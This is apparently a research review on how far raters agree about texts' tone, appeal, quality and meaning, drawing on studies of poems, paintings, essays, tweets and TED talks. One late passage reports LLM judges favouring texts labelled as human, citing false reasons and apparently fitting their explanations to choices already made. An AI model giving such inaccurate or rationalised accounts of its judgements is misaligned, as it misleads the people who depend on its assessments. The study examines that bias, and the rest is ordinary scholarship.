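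When raters identified a post's emotion correctly, the post usually named the emotion or came close, with words such as "happy" or "thank you". Harder posts relied on things the author knew but the raters didn't. One author introduced a pet dove in two cheerful short sentences and marked the post as expressing love, excitement and optimism, which nobody could confidently infer from the text. Many posts from Reddit were replies in conversations the raters had not seen.

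The authors' labels are not a perfect standard either. Two of the researchers, with a senior colleague settling their disagreements, flagged 9.2% of the labels as ones the post could not reasonably justify. Li and colleagues kept these labels in the analysis because nobody else can check what an author felt. An author who remembers being annoyed may also label a post as annoyed even if the text shows no annoyance. Outside raters could then describe the post's tone correctly but misjudge what its author felt.

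For a system meant to detect distress, what the writer feels matters, and even a confident consensus among strangers is poor evidence of that. Poems and novels are different, because Hemingway's mood on the day he wrote a passage would not settle whether the passage is fearful or expectant. If tone means the feeling a text expresses to its readers, agreement among attentive readers is close to the only standard for judging it. Even three similar readers did not agree enough on the finer emotions in *The Old Man and the Sea* to provide that standard.

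## Liking and overall quality: how much taste is shared

Raters who agreed about a text's tone would also agree about how much they liked it if everyone preferred cheerful texts to gloomy ones. In *On the Relation between the General Affective Meaning and the Basic Sublexical*, Ullrich, Aryani and colleagues (2017) collected ratings of both tone and liking for 57 poems from a 1957 collection by the German author Hans Magnus Enzensberger. Enzensberger had sorted the poems into three groups, with 19 friendly, 21 sad and 17 spiteful. The 252 participants read as many poems as they wanted, about four each, so each poem had roughly 19 readers.

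Across the poems, average valence and average liking correlated at 0.59, so either one accounts for about 35% of the variance in the other. The true correlation is probably somewhat higher, because an average of 19 ratings still contains noise. If one reader's ratings had a reliability of 0.35 for valence, the more cautious estimate from single words, and 0.20 for liking, the value for abstract paintings in Leder and colleagues' study, the correlation without noise would be about 0.68. More than half of the variance in liking would still be unrelated to valence.

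Valence and liking differ most clearly in ratings of sad poems. Readers gave sadder poems a more negative valence (a correlation of −0.62) but liked them almost as much as the others (−0.12). The more spiteful a poem was, the less they liked it (−0.46). Jacobs, Hofmann and Kinder (2016), in *On Elementary Affective Decisions*, report that valence accounted for 45% of the variance in liking among the sad poems, 29% among the spiteful ones and 23% among the friendly ones. With about 20 poems in each group, differences of that size could easily be chance.

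The words of a poem were also a better guide to its rated valence than to how much people liked it. The average valence of the words accounted for 41% of the differences in rated valence, whereas the best single predictor of liking, how arousing the words were, accounted for 17%. With further predictors added, the figures were 59% and 23%. These are probably too high, since Ullrich and colleagues chose the predictors from 55 candidates and had only 57 poems to fit. (Jacobs and colleagues, citing the paper before publication, give 47% for liking, but in the published version that is the figure for valence.)

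### Faces, landscapes, artworks and voices

Most measurements of shared taste come from empirical aesthetics, the psychology of what people find beautiful or appealing, and most concern pictures. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, a study led by Edward Vessel, compared several kinds of picture. The middle column below gives the correlation between one rater and the average of the others, which Bruder and colleagues recalculated from the study's open data. The last column gives the square of that correlation, as an estimate of the correlation between two individual raters. This estimate is accurate only for a large panel.

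| Pictures of | One rater with the rest | Two raters, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Landscapes | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Building interiors | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Building exteriors | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Artworks | 0.31 | 0.10 |

Ratings were equally reliable for landscapes and building exteriors, so carelessness doesn't explain the gap between them. People agreed slightly about artworks, whereas opposed tastes would have produced negative correlations. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018), where Vessel worked, therefore overstated the result when it announced that one person's favorite artwork was likely to be another's least favorite.

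Vessel's team suggested that people share taste in natural things because faces and landscapes matter to everyone in similar ways, while buildings and artworks don't. Bruder and colleagues tried to extend this idea to voices. They had 22 classically trained Brazilian singers perform the same melodies as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria, and speak the lyrics as if to an adult and as if to a baby. Every known culture sings, and lullabies are recognizable across cultures, so the researchers expected listeners to agree most about lullabies and least about opera. But agreement was lowest for pop, where one listener's correlation with the rest was 0.40, compared with 0.49 for opera and 0.51 for lullabies.

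The researchers had also expected equal agreement for the two kinds of speech, but it was 0.54 for baby talk and 0.36 for speech to adults. Some listeners said they found the baby talk annoying. A shared dislike of the most exaggerated performances could explain the higher agreement, but a general dislike of baby talk can't, because the correlation compares recordings within one style.

Private taste outweighed shared taste for all five styles, accounting for between 59% (baby talk) and 75% (speech to adults) of stable preference. These percentages exclude listeners' inconsistency, which was considerable. The same person's ratings in the two sessions correlated at only 0.49 on average, and such inconsistency limits how closely listeners can agree with each other.

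Listeners with more musical experience agreed more with the group about singing (correlations of 0.33 to 0.40), but not about speech. Half of the listeners liked opera, and Bruder and colleagues suspect that these listeners shared a standard for how an aria should sound. Opera fans agreed somewhat more with the group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Leder and colleagues tested more directly whether people share a standard they can use in place of their own taste. They told half of the women in their study to ignore their own taste and rate each picture as people in general would. In this half, the beholder index (the private share of stable preference) was 0.68 for paintings and 0.27 for faces, compared with 0.74 and 0.36 for the women who used their own taste.

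For the paintings, the lower index mostly reflects less consistent ratings by the women who rated for others, and hardly any greater agreement. The painting accounted for 17.9% of the variance in their ratings, compared with 15.9% among women who used their own taste, while error accounted for 31.1% compared with 22.6%. Women who rated for others were also poor at guessing other people's taste in paintings. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98 for faces but only 0.64 for paintings, although the averages for paintings were reliable enough (0.92 in each group) to allow a correlation above 0.9.

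A similar problem could affect judgments of literary quality. A rater told to judge how good a poem is, whether or not they like it, needs some idea of what other people would count as good. The women in this study had such an idea for faces but only a weak one for abstract paintings. Few of them knew much about art, so the result might not hold for people with art training.

### Shared meaning as a source of shared taste

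In *Beauty and the beholder*, Vessel and Rubin (2010) proposed that people agree on which pictures they like when the pictures mean the same thing to them. They asked people to choose the image they preferred from pairs of real-world scenes and pairs of unfamiliar abstract images. Each person's preferences were stable for both kinds, but people agreed with each other far less about the abstract images.

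Their explanation is based on the associations a picture brings to mind. Most people have pleasant associations with a garden and dull or unpleasant ones with a concrete car park, so they tend to prefer a photograph of the garden. A magnified crystal or a computer-generated pattern reminds each viewer of something different, so preferences diverge. On this account, agreement about scenes depends less on colors and shapes than on what people know about the places shown.

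Vessel and Rubin inferred the associations from the pattern of preferences. In *Shared liking and association valence for representational art but not abstract art* (2015), Schepman, Rodway and colleagues asked viewers for their associations directly. The first experiment was only a check on whether the difference in agreement also held for works of art. In it, 18 students rated 20 representational and 20 abstract pictures by little-known artists. In the second, 24 adults looked at 11 pictures of each kind and wrote down up to five thoughts that each one brought to mind, then rated each thought on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The figures below are average correlations between pairs of raters.

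| Question | Representational, first experiment | Abstract, first experiment | Representational, second experiment | Abstract, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much do you like it? | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| How negative or positive is it? | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| How interesting is it? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| How colorful is it? | 0.50 | 0.55 | not asked | not asked |
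| Valence of the rater's own thoughts | not asked | not asked | 0.29 | 0.03 |

The new evidence, in the last row, is that different people's thoughts about a representational picture tended to be similarly pleasant or unpleasant, while their thoughts about an abstract picture showed almost no such agreement. The color row shows that people agreed slightly more on how colorful the abstract pictures were than on how colorful the representational ones were, which rules out the possibility that they can't rate abstract pictures consistently.

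Raters also agreed more on valence than on liking for both kinds of picture, as Belfi and colleagues' readers did for poems. The valence question here asked how negative or positive "you find" the picture, which falls somewhere between asking about the picture's tone and asking what the rater felt. For representational art, people agreed less on interest than on liking, so agreement on one evaluative question is a poor guide to agreement on another.

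This may not confirm Vessel and Rubin's account. Schepman and colleagues acknowledge that they measured shared valence rather than shared content. Two people can both have pleasant thoughts about a painting of a boat when one remembers a holiday and the other admires the brushwork. It is also unclear whether pleasant thoughts make people like a picture or liking it makes their thoughts more pleasant.

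There were also only 23 raters. The significance tests treat the 253 pairs they form as separate observations, so the published p-values exaggerate the certainty. Schepman and colleagues also found that the valence of people's thoughts predicted liking better for representational pictures (correlation 0.92) than for abstract ones (0.61). With 11 pictures of each kind, this difference is significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test.

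Private taste may also have simpler causes than private associations. Spehar, Walker and Taylor (2016), in *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns*, showed people computer-generated patterns that ranged from smooth blobs to fine grain. About half of the viewers preferred patterns in the middle of the range, about 20% liked a pattern more the smoother it was, another 20% liked it more the sharper it was, and the remaining 10% had no clear preference. The average across all viewers also favored the middle, a preference that earlier researchers had taken to be nearly universal.

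In a second experiment, people kept the same preferences across different types of pattern. People can therefore disagree about meaningless images because some consistently prefer smooth textures and others sharp ones, even if they don't see different things in the images. Readers might likewise differ in how much they like rhyme or long sentences, even when they understand a text the same way.

### Would readers who agree on a poem's meaning agree on liking it?

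If people like the same poems because they interpret them the same way, readers who disagree about what a poem means should also tend to disagree about how much they like it. Low agreement on interpretation would then partly explain low agreement on liking. For example, if one reader takes a poem for a sincere love lyric and another takes it for a parody, they are rating different interpretations of it.

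The picture studies support this only indirectly. Poems are more like representational pictures than abstract ones, because everyone who knows the language can recognize the frog and the pond in a haiku. Yet Belfi and colleagues found that readers disagreed strongly about which poems were appealing. Recognizable content is therefore not enough to produce shared taste, though it may increase it. Even for representational art, the liking ratings of two of Schepman and colleagues' raters correlated at only 0.21 or 0.33.

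To test directly whether the shared-meaning account applies to poems, a researcher would need the same readers to rate how much they like each poem and say what they think it means. For each poem, the researcher could then check whether liking scores are closer between readers who interpret it the same way than between readers who interpret it differently. Subtracting each reader's average score first would keep generous and harsh raters from distorting the comparison. If the account applies, readers who share an interpretation should have closer scores.

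That result could still arise because people who enjoy a poem read it more generously. An experiment could address this by giving half of the readers a short note that settles an ambiguity, such as who is speaking, and giving the others no note. If the note brought liking scores closer together without simply raising or lowering them all, that would be good evidence that the scores had differed because readers disagreed about the meaning. Belfi and colleagues did not ask readers what the poems meant, so their data can't show whether interpretation affects liking or liking affects interpretation.

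Agreement on liking poems is not always low. In the 1920s, the critic I. A. Richards had about a hundred literature students write comments on 13 poems of differing quality, and concluded that each student had reached a different verdict. The psychologists Martindale and Dailey later reanalysed his data and ran two new studies with the same poems. Jacobs and colleagues report that agreement in these studies was better than chance on 37 of 40 scales, and very high for liking. They give no coefficient, so "very high" could describe the reliability of a large group's average rather than the agreement between two students. Still, a mix of good and bad poems should produce more agreement than haiku that are all by masters of the form.

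### Different reasons for liking the same story

Readers who understand a story in the same way may still like it for different reasons. *Different routes to liking* combines three experiments in which 270 Dutch speakers, most of them students, each read two to four of nine literary short stories. After each story, they rated how well 11 adjectives described it, including "boring", "tragic", "ominous", "witty" and "beautiful". The adjectives fell into five groups, which the researchers called interest, sadness, suspense, amusement and beauty.

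They then estimated how strongly each group predicted a reader's overall rating, letting the strength vary from reader to reader. Readers generally liked stories they found interesting, amusing, suspenseful or beautiful. The estimated link between interest and liking was positive for every reader, but stronger for some than for others. When interest strongly predicted a reader's rating, sadness tended to matter little. Neither how much people read nor how many authors' names they recognized explained these differences.

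An overall score doesn't show any of this. Two readers may both give a story six out of seven but agree about little else, because one laughed and the other was caught up in the suspense. Readers may also agree that a story is sad and slow but score it six and three because only one of them minds. The study's overall question was also ambiguous. It asked how readers liked the story, but the scale ran from "very bad" to "very good", so some may have rated their enjoyment and others the story's quality.

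The evidence that readers weigh the five qualities differently is weaker than the evidence that the qualities matter in general. The average reader rated fewer than three stories, which is far too few to work out how one person weighs five qualities. The statistical model therefore also uses other readers' ratings to estimate each reader's weights, and these individual estimates are uncertain. For interest, the strength of the link varies between readers with an estimated standard deviation of 0.16 (uncertainty range 0.02 to 0.28). A standard deviation can't be negative, so a range above zero isn't evidence that readers differ, and the lower end is compatible with almost no difference.

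An overall rating also sums up an experience that changes over time. Isik and Vessel (2019), in *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, had people turn a dial to rate their enjoyment of 30-second films of dance and landscapes as they watched. Some turned it constantly and others only slowly, and how they turned it depended more on the viewer than on the film. Readers of a 15-minute story have far more time for their enjoyment to rise and fall, and each has to decide how much a weak opening or a good ending should count.

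### Expert and student ratings of the same poems

How people came to like a text did not depend on how well read they were, but expertise can make a large difference when people judge quality. Psychologists who study creativity often use Teresa Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique, in which experts in a field independently rate a set of works relative to each other, using their own sense of what is creative. The experts get no rubric or rater training, so any agreement has to come from standards they already share.

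In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2008), Kaufman, Baer and colleagues tested whether nonexperts could replace experts as raters of creativity. Ten experts and 106 college students rated the same 205 short poems. The average rating was more reliable for the students (0.94) than for the experts (0.83) because there were more than ten times as many students. With only ten students, its reliability would have been about 0.6 by the Spearman-Brown formula. The reliability of a single rater was about 0.33 for an expert and 0.13 for a student.

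The students' and experts' average ratings of the poems' creativity correlated at only 0.22. Noise can't explain this, because both averages were reliable, and correcting for the remaining noise raises the correlation only to about 0.25. The students as a group had a consistent view of which poems were creative, but it was mostly unrelated to the experts' view. Reliable average ratings from one population therefore don't show that another population would give similar ratings.

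The experts may agree because they notice qualities that students miss, such as whether an image is fresh or a cliché, or because they have read the same books and learned to admire the same things. The ratings alone don't show which explanation is right, since either would produce agreement among experts and a low correlation with students' ratings.

### Graders who value different things in an essay

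Teachers' and examiners' judgments of overall quality have practical consequences, and a classic study of essay marking shows how much their approaches can differ. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton sent 300 essays by first-year college students to 53 readers from six occupations, including English teachers, scientists, lawyers and editors. The readers sorted the essays into nine grades by general merit, each using their own idea of good writing.

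Every essay received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven of the nine. This spread partly reflects the number of readers. The count of different grades can only grow as more people grade an essay, and one unusual grade out of 53 can raise it. The typical correlation between two readers, 0.31, is a better measure of agreement. It is low for a decision about a student's future, though about as high as the agreement on liking representational art in Schepman and colleagues' first experiment.

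Diederich and colleagues then grouped readers who gave similar grades and used the readers' comments to work out what each group cared about. They found five groups, which responded mainly to an essay's ideas, its organization, its wording, its errors of grammar and spelling, or its style and personality. Two readers could therefore agree that an essay was dull but correct, and one could still give it a high grade and the other a low one.

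Some of the disagreement that looked random therefore came from raters consistently using different criteria, much as some readers may care more about suspense than beauty in a story. This suggests that telling markers how much each quality should count would probably make grades more consistent, but only because somebody would already have decided whether ideas matter more than spelling. Such instructions are less useful for finding out which texts people prefer, because raters would be applying that decision instead of their own preferences.

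### When an overall quality score is reliable

The number of raters makes the most predictable difference. Suppose a researcher wants an average-rating reliability of 0.80. The Spearman-Brown formula, solved for the number of raters, gives

raters needed = 4 × (1 − r) / r

where r is the single-rater reliability. This comes to about 27 of the students who rated poems, 16 of the women who rated abstract paintings, 9 of the essay readers, or 8 of the poetry experts. One or two raters would be far too few in any of these cases.

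The range of texts matters just as much, because it changes the single-rater reliability. If 16 raters are enough for one set of texts, 4 would be enough for a set whose quality is spread twice as widely, and 64 would be needed for a set with half the spread.

The comparison between experts and students suggests that similar training can reduce the number of raters needed, but the score then represents only the judgment of people with that training. The experts' average ratings would have predicted only about 5% of the variance in the students' averages. If taste is mostly private, even the average of a large and representative panel is a weak guide to what a single reader will like.

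## What a text means: evidence from poems and from unstated content

The idea that readers rarely agree on what a poem means owes much to an exercise that Richards, a Cambridge lecturer, set in the 1920s and described in *Practical Criticism* (1929). He handed out printed poems, four at a time, without the poets' names, and gave his audiences a week to comment freely and anonymously on each one. Most were studying for honours in English. About 60% handed in comments. They also recorded how many separate readings they had given each poem, and few gave fewer than four, so the comments come from people who cared about poetry and had taken some trouble.

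In Gerard Manley Hopkins's "Spring and Fall", the sixth of the book's 13 poems, an adult speaks to a child, Margaret, who is crying over the falling leaves. Richards discusses its readers under headings that include "alternative readings" and "blank incomprehension". One hard line is "And yet you will weep and know why." If "will" is an ordinary future, the adult is predicting that Margaret will cry again when she is older and understand why. If it means "insist on", Margaret is refusing to stop crying now and wants to be told why. At the end, the adult names the cause as "the blight man was born for", which could be death, the loss of innocence or original sin. Readers could differ on both points and still agree that the poem is sad.

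A reader who thought that Goldengrove, the wood in the poem, was a person would be making a mistake. Richards says the fundamental difficulty in reading poetry is making out the plain sense, and he lists the inability to do so among the students' main failings. Mistakes and rival readings both lower agreement, but only rival readings are evidence that a poem supports more than one meaning.

Richards divided meaning into sense, feeling (the speaker's attitude to the subject), tone (the speaker's attitude to the listener) and intention. Emotional tone, as psychologists measure it, is closest to his "feeling". So in his terms, people who agree that a poem is mournful agree on part of its meaning.

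Free comments show what kinds of disagreement occur, but they are a poor guide to how common disagreement is. If one student writes about a poem's rhythm and another about its religion, they haven't contradicted each other. Richards also chose which comments to print. He wanted a record of the range of opinion, which he called "field-work in comparative ideology", so he had little reason to print many comments that gave the same sensible paraphrase.

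### A replication that found agreement

The psychologist Colin Martindale (2007), in *Response*, argues that Richards was struck by the students' disagreements and overlooked their far more numerous agreements. Martindale and Dailey applied a simple statistic to data in an appendix of Richards's book and found that the students had agreed quite well. In 1995 they published a repeat of the study that used both rating scales and written essays. Martindale concludes that people agree on the interpretation of poems about as much as they agree on anything else, and that any theory based on Richards's mistake fails.

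The reanalysis is weaker evidence about meaning than this suggests. The book's only appendix that records readers' judgements gives the relative popularity of the poems. The statistic therefore shows that students tended to favour the same poems, but two students can both dislike a poem and still understand it differently.

According to *I. A. Richards, 1893--1979*, an online notebook page, those verdicts almost exactly reversed the usual ranking of the poets. They therefore seem to have had a pattern, since all the poems would have been about equally popular if each student had judged at random.

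The replication is better evidence because it used new readers and new questions. But Martindale gives no figures for how closely the readers agreed, and statistically significant agreement can still be very small.

If 50 people rated 13 poems on one scale, an estimated single-rater reliability of only about 0.015 would be statistically significant. This would show that readers' ratings depend on the poem, even though any two readers would hardly agree more than by chance.

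What the scales measured also matters, but Martindale does not say how many concerned meaning and how many concerned mood or liking. Even a scale about content may not measure the part of an interpretation that readers dispute. For example, readers of "Spring and Fall" might all give it six out of seven for being about loss but disagree about what Margaret is losing. Richards had also chosen the poems to represent as many types of poetry as possible, and a wide range of texts raises agreement.

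"About as much as anything else" is also a vague benchmark, because in studies of liking the correlation between two raters ranges from 0.02 for one set of abstract pictures to roughly 0.7 for faces. Without figures from Martindale, we can't place poems within this range. His results are a good reason to reject the claim that readers show virtually no agreement, and a hundred readers probably don't produce a hundred unrelated readings of a poem. But any two readers could still disagree a great deal.

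### Measuring the variety of free answers

The essays should be the better test, because readers had to write their own interpretation instead of rating a poem on a scale someone else chose. But essays never match word for word, so someone has to judge which ones give the same interpretation.

Metaphors have this problem on a small scale. Jacobs and colleagues point out that an idiom has a standard meaning, which people retrieve from memory, whereas even a worn metaphor can mean different things in different contexts. One way to measure the variety is to ask readers to explain a metaphor in their own words, sort the explanations into groups, and calculate the entropy of the groups:

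entropy = −Σ pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of readers whose explanation falls into group i. Öhman and colleagues used the two-answer version of this measure, for whether an emotion is present or absent. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally popular explanations that would have the same entropy.

Suppose ten readers explain "the blight man was born for". Five say death, three say the loss of innocence and two say original sin. The entropy is 1.49 bits, equivalent to 2.8 equally popular explanations. If nine of ten readers give the standard meaning of an idiom and one gets it wrong, the entropy is 0.47 bits, equivalent to 1.4.

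The result depends heavily on how the coder sorts the answers. A coder who treats original sin and the loss of innocence as the same idea would put five readers in each of two groups, and the entropy would fall to 1.00. A coder who sorts all ten answers under "human suffering" would find no variety. Martindale reports that the essays gave very clear results but does not describe how the essays were compared, so it is hard to know how detailed the agreement was.

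Readers may agree on which passages need interpreting before they agree on an interpretation. Miall (1990), in *Readers' Responses to Narrative*, had people respond to a Virginia Woolf story phrase by phrase and analysed two of the records in detail. The two readers tended to pick out the same phrases to interpret, connect the same phrases with one another, and anticipate the same later themes. Miall took this as a sign that readers discover a structure already in the story. Two readers are too few to establish that, but the result would explain how people can disagree about a story and still find each other's interpretations relevant.

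### From tone to theme

If thinking about a poem's tone helps people interpret it, then tone and meaning are related. Levine and Horton (2013), in *Using affective appraisal to help readers construct literary interpretations*, tested this at a large public high school in the American Midwest. For four weeks, 37 students practised deciding whether a text was positive, negative or both, then finding the details that had given them this impression, and then explaining why each detail seemed positive or negative. One student said that the dark window in Edward Hopper's painting of a diner at night seemed negative because it suggested loneliness. Another 42 students, with a different teacher, had ordinary lessons on interpretation.

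Each student wrote about the meaning of one of two poems before the lessons and about both afterwards. One poem was Randall Jarrell's "The Death of the Ball Turret Gunner", in which a crew washes a dead airman out of his gun turret with a hose. Two coders sorted the answers into literal summaries, local interpretations (such as a remark about a character's feelings) and themes (general statements about people or society).

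| | Ordinary lessons, before | Ordinary lessons, after | Valence routine, before | Valence routine, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal summary | 60% | 45% | 76% | 1% |
| Local interpretation | 29% | 22% | 19% | 33% |
| Theme | 12% | 33% | 5% | 66% |

The improvement also carried over to the poem that students had not seen before. On a six-point version of the scoring, 35 of the 37 students who had learned the routine scored higher on this poem than on their first, compared with 16 of the other 42 students.

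The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking about valence, because students who learned the routine also practised sentence openings such as "This text condemns a world in which…", which are hard to finish without stating a theme. Levine and Horton acknowledge that the openings alone might have produced the gains, and that any explicit method might have worked just as well. Levine also helped to teach the routine and was one of the two coders. They describe an earlier experiment with fables that supports the link between valence and theme. Younger children who had to say whether what happened was good or bad, and why, got better at stating themes than children who only had to say what happened. Their improvement did not extend to fables on different themes.

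Tone also limits which interpretations are plausible. When a student wrote that Jarrell's gunner was proud and happy to be at war, the coders marked the claim as unsupported because the poem gives no sign of either feeling. A reader who misreads the tone of this poem will almost certainly misread its theme too.

But readers who agree on a poem's tone can still disagree about its theme. After the lessons, one student wrote that the poem condemns a world where dead fighters "seem to be spit on afterwards", and another that it condemns a world where there will always be war, even in dreams. Both answers treat the poem as bleak, and the coders accepted both as themes, but the first is about disrespect for the dead and the second is about war being inescapable. The scoring rewarded any theme that the poem could support, so the gains show that students interpreted more, not that they agreed more.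 For the same reason, the coders' high agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.84) is about how far an answer goes beyond summary, not about what the poems mean.

Before the lessons, how well students felt they understood a poem was unrelated to their scores in either group. A rater's confidence may therefore be little help in telling mistakes from rival readings.

### Supplying the missing part of an argument

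Readers of everyday prose often have to work out what the writer left unsaid. If someone refuses a vaccine because they want to have children one day, the unstated premise is that the vaccine causes infertility. Arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion are called enthymemes. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) asked trained raters to look for enthymemes in 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 or immigration.

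Raters decided whether each tweet was missing a premise, a conclusion, or neither. The missing part had to express a stance on the topic, and at least two other parts of the argument had to be explicit. Raters then divided the tweet into its premises and conclusion and wrote out the missing statement. Three raters labelled each batch of about 185 tweets, and Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753.

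| Raters | Alpha in each batch | Raw agreement in each batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.753, 0.693 | 91.0%, 85.7% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.544, 0.381, 0.324 | 80.5%, 72.8%, 74.8% |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.280, 0.218 | 56.8%, 51.9% |

Pastor and Oostdijk conclude that agreement depended mainly on who the raters were. The best evidence is a further set of 186 tweets labelled by all five raters, where raters 1, 2 and 3 also agreed closely with one another (a kappa of up to 0.80 for a pair), while raters 4 and 5 agreed less with everyone. But the alpha for raters 2, 3 and 4 varied between batches, from 0.324 to 0.544, so the tweets or the raters' tiredness must have mattered as well. Most raters found more than two hours of this work a day excruciating.

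Some raters probably needed less evidence than others to label something as missing. Alpha and raw agreement together imply that the agreement expected by chance was about 0.64 in the best batch and 0.38 in the worst. It would be 0.33 if the three labels were equally common. Since "neither" was the most common label overall, raters in the worst batch must have reported missing premises and conclusions much more often than raters in the best one. If one rater finds an unstated premise in most political tweets and another wants clear evidence of it, alpha will be low even if they understand every tweet the same way.

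The alphas measure agreement on the labels but not on the missing statements that the raters wrote, which are the most interpretive part of the task. One tweet called it an outrage that false data had supported a recommendation to vaccinate children, and said that it was all about socialist control. The first rater supplied the premise that using false data in this way is outrageous and calls for action. The second supplied a broader premise, that manipulating data and suppressing scrutiny serves a control agenda instead of public health. A third found no missing part. The first two count as agreeing, although they attributed different beliefs to the author. All three could presumably tell that the author was angry.

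Pastor and Oostdijk distinguish inconsistent answers, which come from the difficulty of the task, from genuine disagreement about what the author implied. Their example of genuine disagreement is a sarcastic tweet about being free to refuse the vaccine and free to travel. One rater thought it implied there was no real choice, while two thought nothing was left unstated. The distinction makes sense, but the agreement figures can't separate the two, because they don't compare raters with their own earlier answers.

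A small experiment by Pastor and Oostdijk offers indirect evidence that the disagreement isn't all noise. They trained one language model on the majority label for each tweet and another on estimated probabilities that preserved the raters' disagreement. In a test set, the second model found 71% of the tweets with a missing part, and the first found 61%. There were only about 50 such tweets, so the second model found five more. They also trained the second model with a different objective, which could explain the difference.

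The best batch has a higher alpha than any of the collections of sentences rated for valence (0.34 to 0.72), and the worst batch has a lower alpha than all of them, so these results don't support a general claim that raters agree less on interpretation than on tone. A team of similar people with the same training can agree closely on whether an argument has an unstated part, perhaps more closely than strangers agree on whether a sentence is cheerful.

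### Whether a sentence evaluates, and what kind of evaluation it makes

Raters of tweets sometimes agreed that something was missing but disagreed on whether it was a premise or a conclusion. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, found a similar pattern with evaluative language, which expresses a speaker's feelings or opinions. They divided 22 TED talks among 24 student linguists so that two students labelled every sentence of each talk. The students first decided whether a sentence was evaluative and, if it was, assigned it one or more of three labels: affect (the speaker's emotion), judgement (an assessment of people's character or behaviour) and appreciation (an assessment of things, performances or events).

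When two students marked whether each sentence in a talk was evaluative, kappa was above 0.50 in four of the eleven subject areas (education, entertainment, politics and technology) and much lower in history and psychology. They generally agreed much less on the kind of evaluation. Alpha for one kind, judgement, ranged from −0.04 to 0.42 across subject areas, and no kind exceeded 0.54. As with the presence and strength of emotions, the two sets of figures cover different sentences, because agreement on the kind was measured only on sentences that both students called evaluative.

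Many of the disagreements were about the target of an opinion. One speaker said, "I think it's been a weird 100 years." One student labelled this appreciation, because it assesses a period of time, and the other labelled it judgement, perhaps because "weird" usually describes people. Another speaker mentioned people who didn't really like the music. One student marked this as affect, although the instructions were to label only the speaker's own emotions. The other marked it as a judgement of those people. The labels in these two cases don't imply any disagreement about whether the remark was favourable.

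In one of the deeper disagreements, a student read the sentence "We have knowledge" as a plain fact, while another student and a more experienced linguist thought it implied approval. Deciding whether a tweet contains an unstated premise is similar, because in both cases the words report a fact and the rater has to guess whether the speaker meant more.

Better conditions would probably have raised agreement. None of the students was a native English speaker, some knew little about the subjects of the talks, and pairs could not discuss their answers. Imamovic and colleagues also blame fatigue and the instruction to label whole sentences, since a long sentence can contain two evaluations and each student may notice only one. But students with excellent English disagreed too, especially about implied evaluations.

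Agreement between students was not a reliable sign that they had applied the categories correctly. The pair who labelled the talks on entertainment had among the highest agreement with each other on which sentences were evaluative, but among the lowest with the experienced linguist. The linguist labelled only 40 sentences in each subject area, so the comparison with the linguist is rough.

### Interpreting the reasons for a preference

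To learn from raters' explanations why they prefer one text to another, a coder must decide which quality each explanation mentions and whether that quality counts for or against the text. Haverals and Martin (2026) applied this kind of coding to explanations by LLM judges in *The Human-Authorship Halo*. The texts came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles, and from language models that had rewritten the same story. Fourteen models chose which of two versions better fitted a given style, then explained their choice.

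Each judge saw the same pair of texts twice, once with the human and AI versions labelled correctly and once with the labels swapped. This produced 5,846 pairs of explanations. Three language models coded each explanation for six criteria, such as obeying a formal rule, clarity and novelty, and recorded which text each criterion favoured. Haverals and Martin counted a change only if at least two models agreed, for both explanations, that the criterion was present and on which text it favoured.

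When both explanations discussed whether the texts obeyed a formal rule, swapping the labels changed which text this criterion favoured in 30.1% of cases, compared with 13.1% for novelty and 9.0% for clarity. Depending on the criterion, 85% to 97% of the changes favoured whichever text had the human label. Judges who saw the correct labels praised the heavy phonetic spelling in the translation of Queneau's Cockney version as a commitment to the accent. With the labels swapped, judges called the same version caricatured or nearly incomprehensible. Here the labels changed whether judges treated the same feature as a strength, so knowing which features a judge mentions isn't enough to predict its preference.

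Some of the judges' reasons were false. One judge praised GPT-4's attempt at a version without the letter "e" for leaving the letter out, though it contained nine. The judges also wrote their explanations after choosing, so they may have been justifying choices made on other grounds. When a judge changed its choice after the labels were swapped, at least one criterion switched from favoring one version to favoring the other in 96% of cases, compared with about 1% when the choice stayed the same. One would expect this if the judges wrote their explanations to fit their choices.

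Human readers may be more consistent than language models. In a related experiment with 556 people, swapping the labels changed how often they chose the AI text by 13.7 percentage points, compared with 34.3 points for the models. But the people gave only their choices, so the experiment doesn't show whether their reasons would also have changed.

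## Is the gap about the subject of the question or its format?

Researchers usually ask about tone in a coarse format, such as a scale from negative to positive, and about meaning in a fine one, such as a long list of categories or an essay. Higher agreement on tone could therefore come from the subject of the question or from its format. Öhman and colleagues argue more broadly that a measure of agreement reflects what raters judge, which answers they can give, who they are and which statistic the researcher chooses.

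Separating the effects of subject and format requires evidence on coarse and fine questions about both tone and meaning. Figures for fine questions about meaning are the hardest to find, because so many of those questions are open-ended. One useful case is in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026), where three professional lexicographers decided which dictionary sense a word had in each of 363 passages.

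| | Tone | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse question | Belfi and colleagues' readers generally agreed on how positive or negative poems were | Raters deciding whether a tweet lacked a premise or conclusion had alphas from 0.22 to 0.75 |
| Fine question | Three readers naming the emotions in a Hemingway novel had alphas from 0.09 to 0.28 | Three lexicographers choosing among word senses had a kappa of 0.54 |

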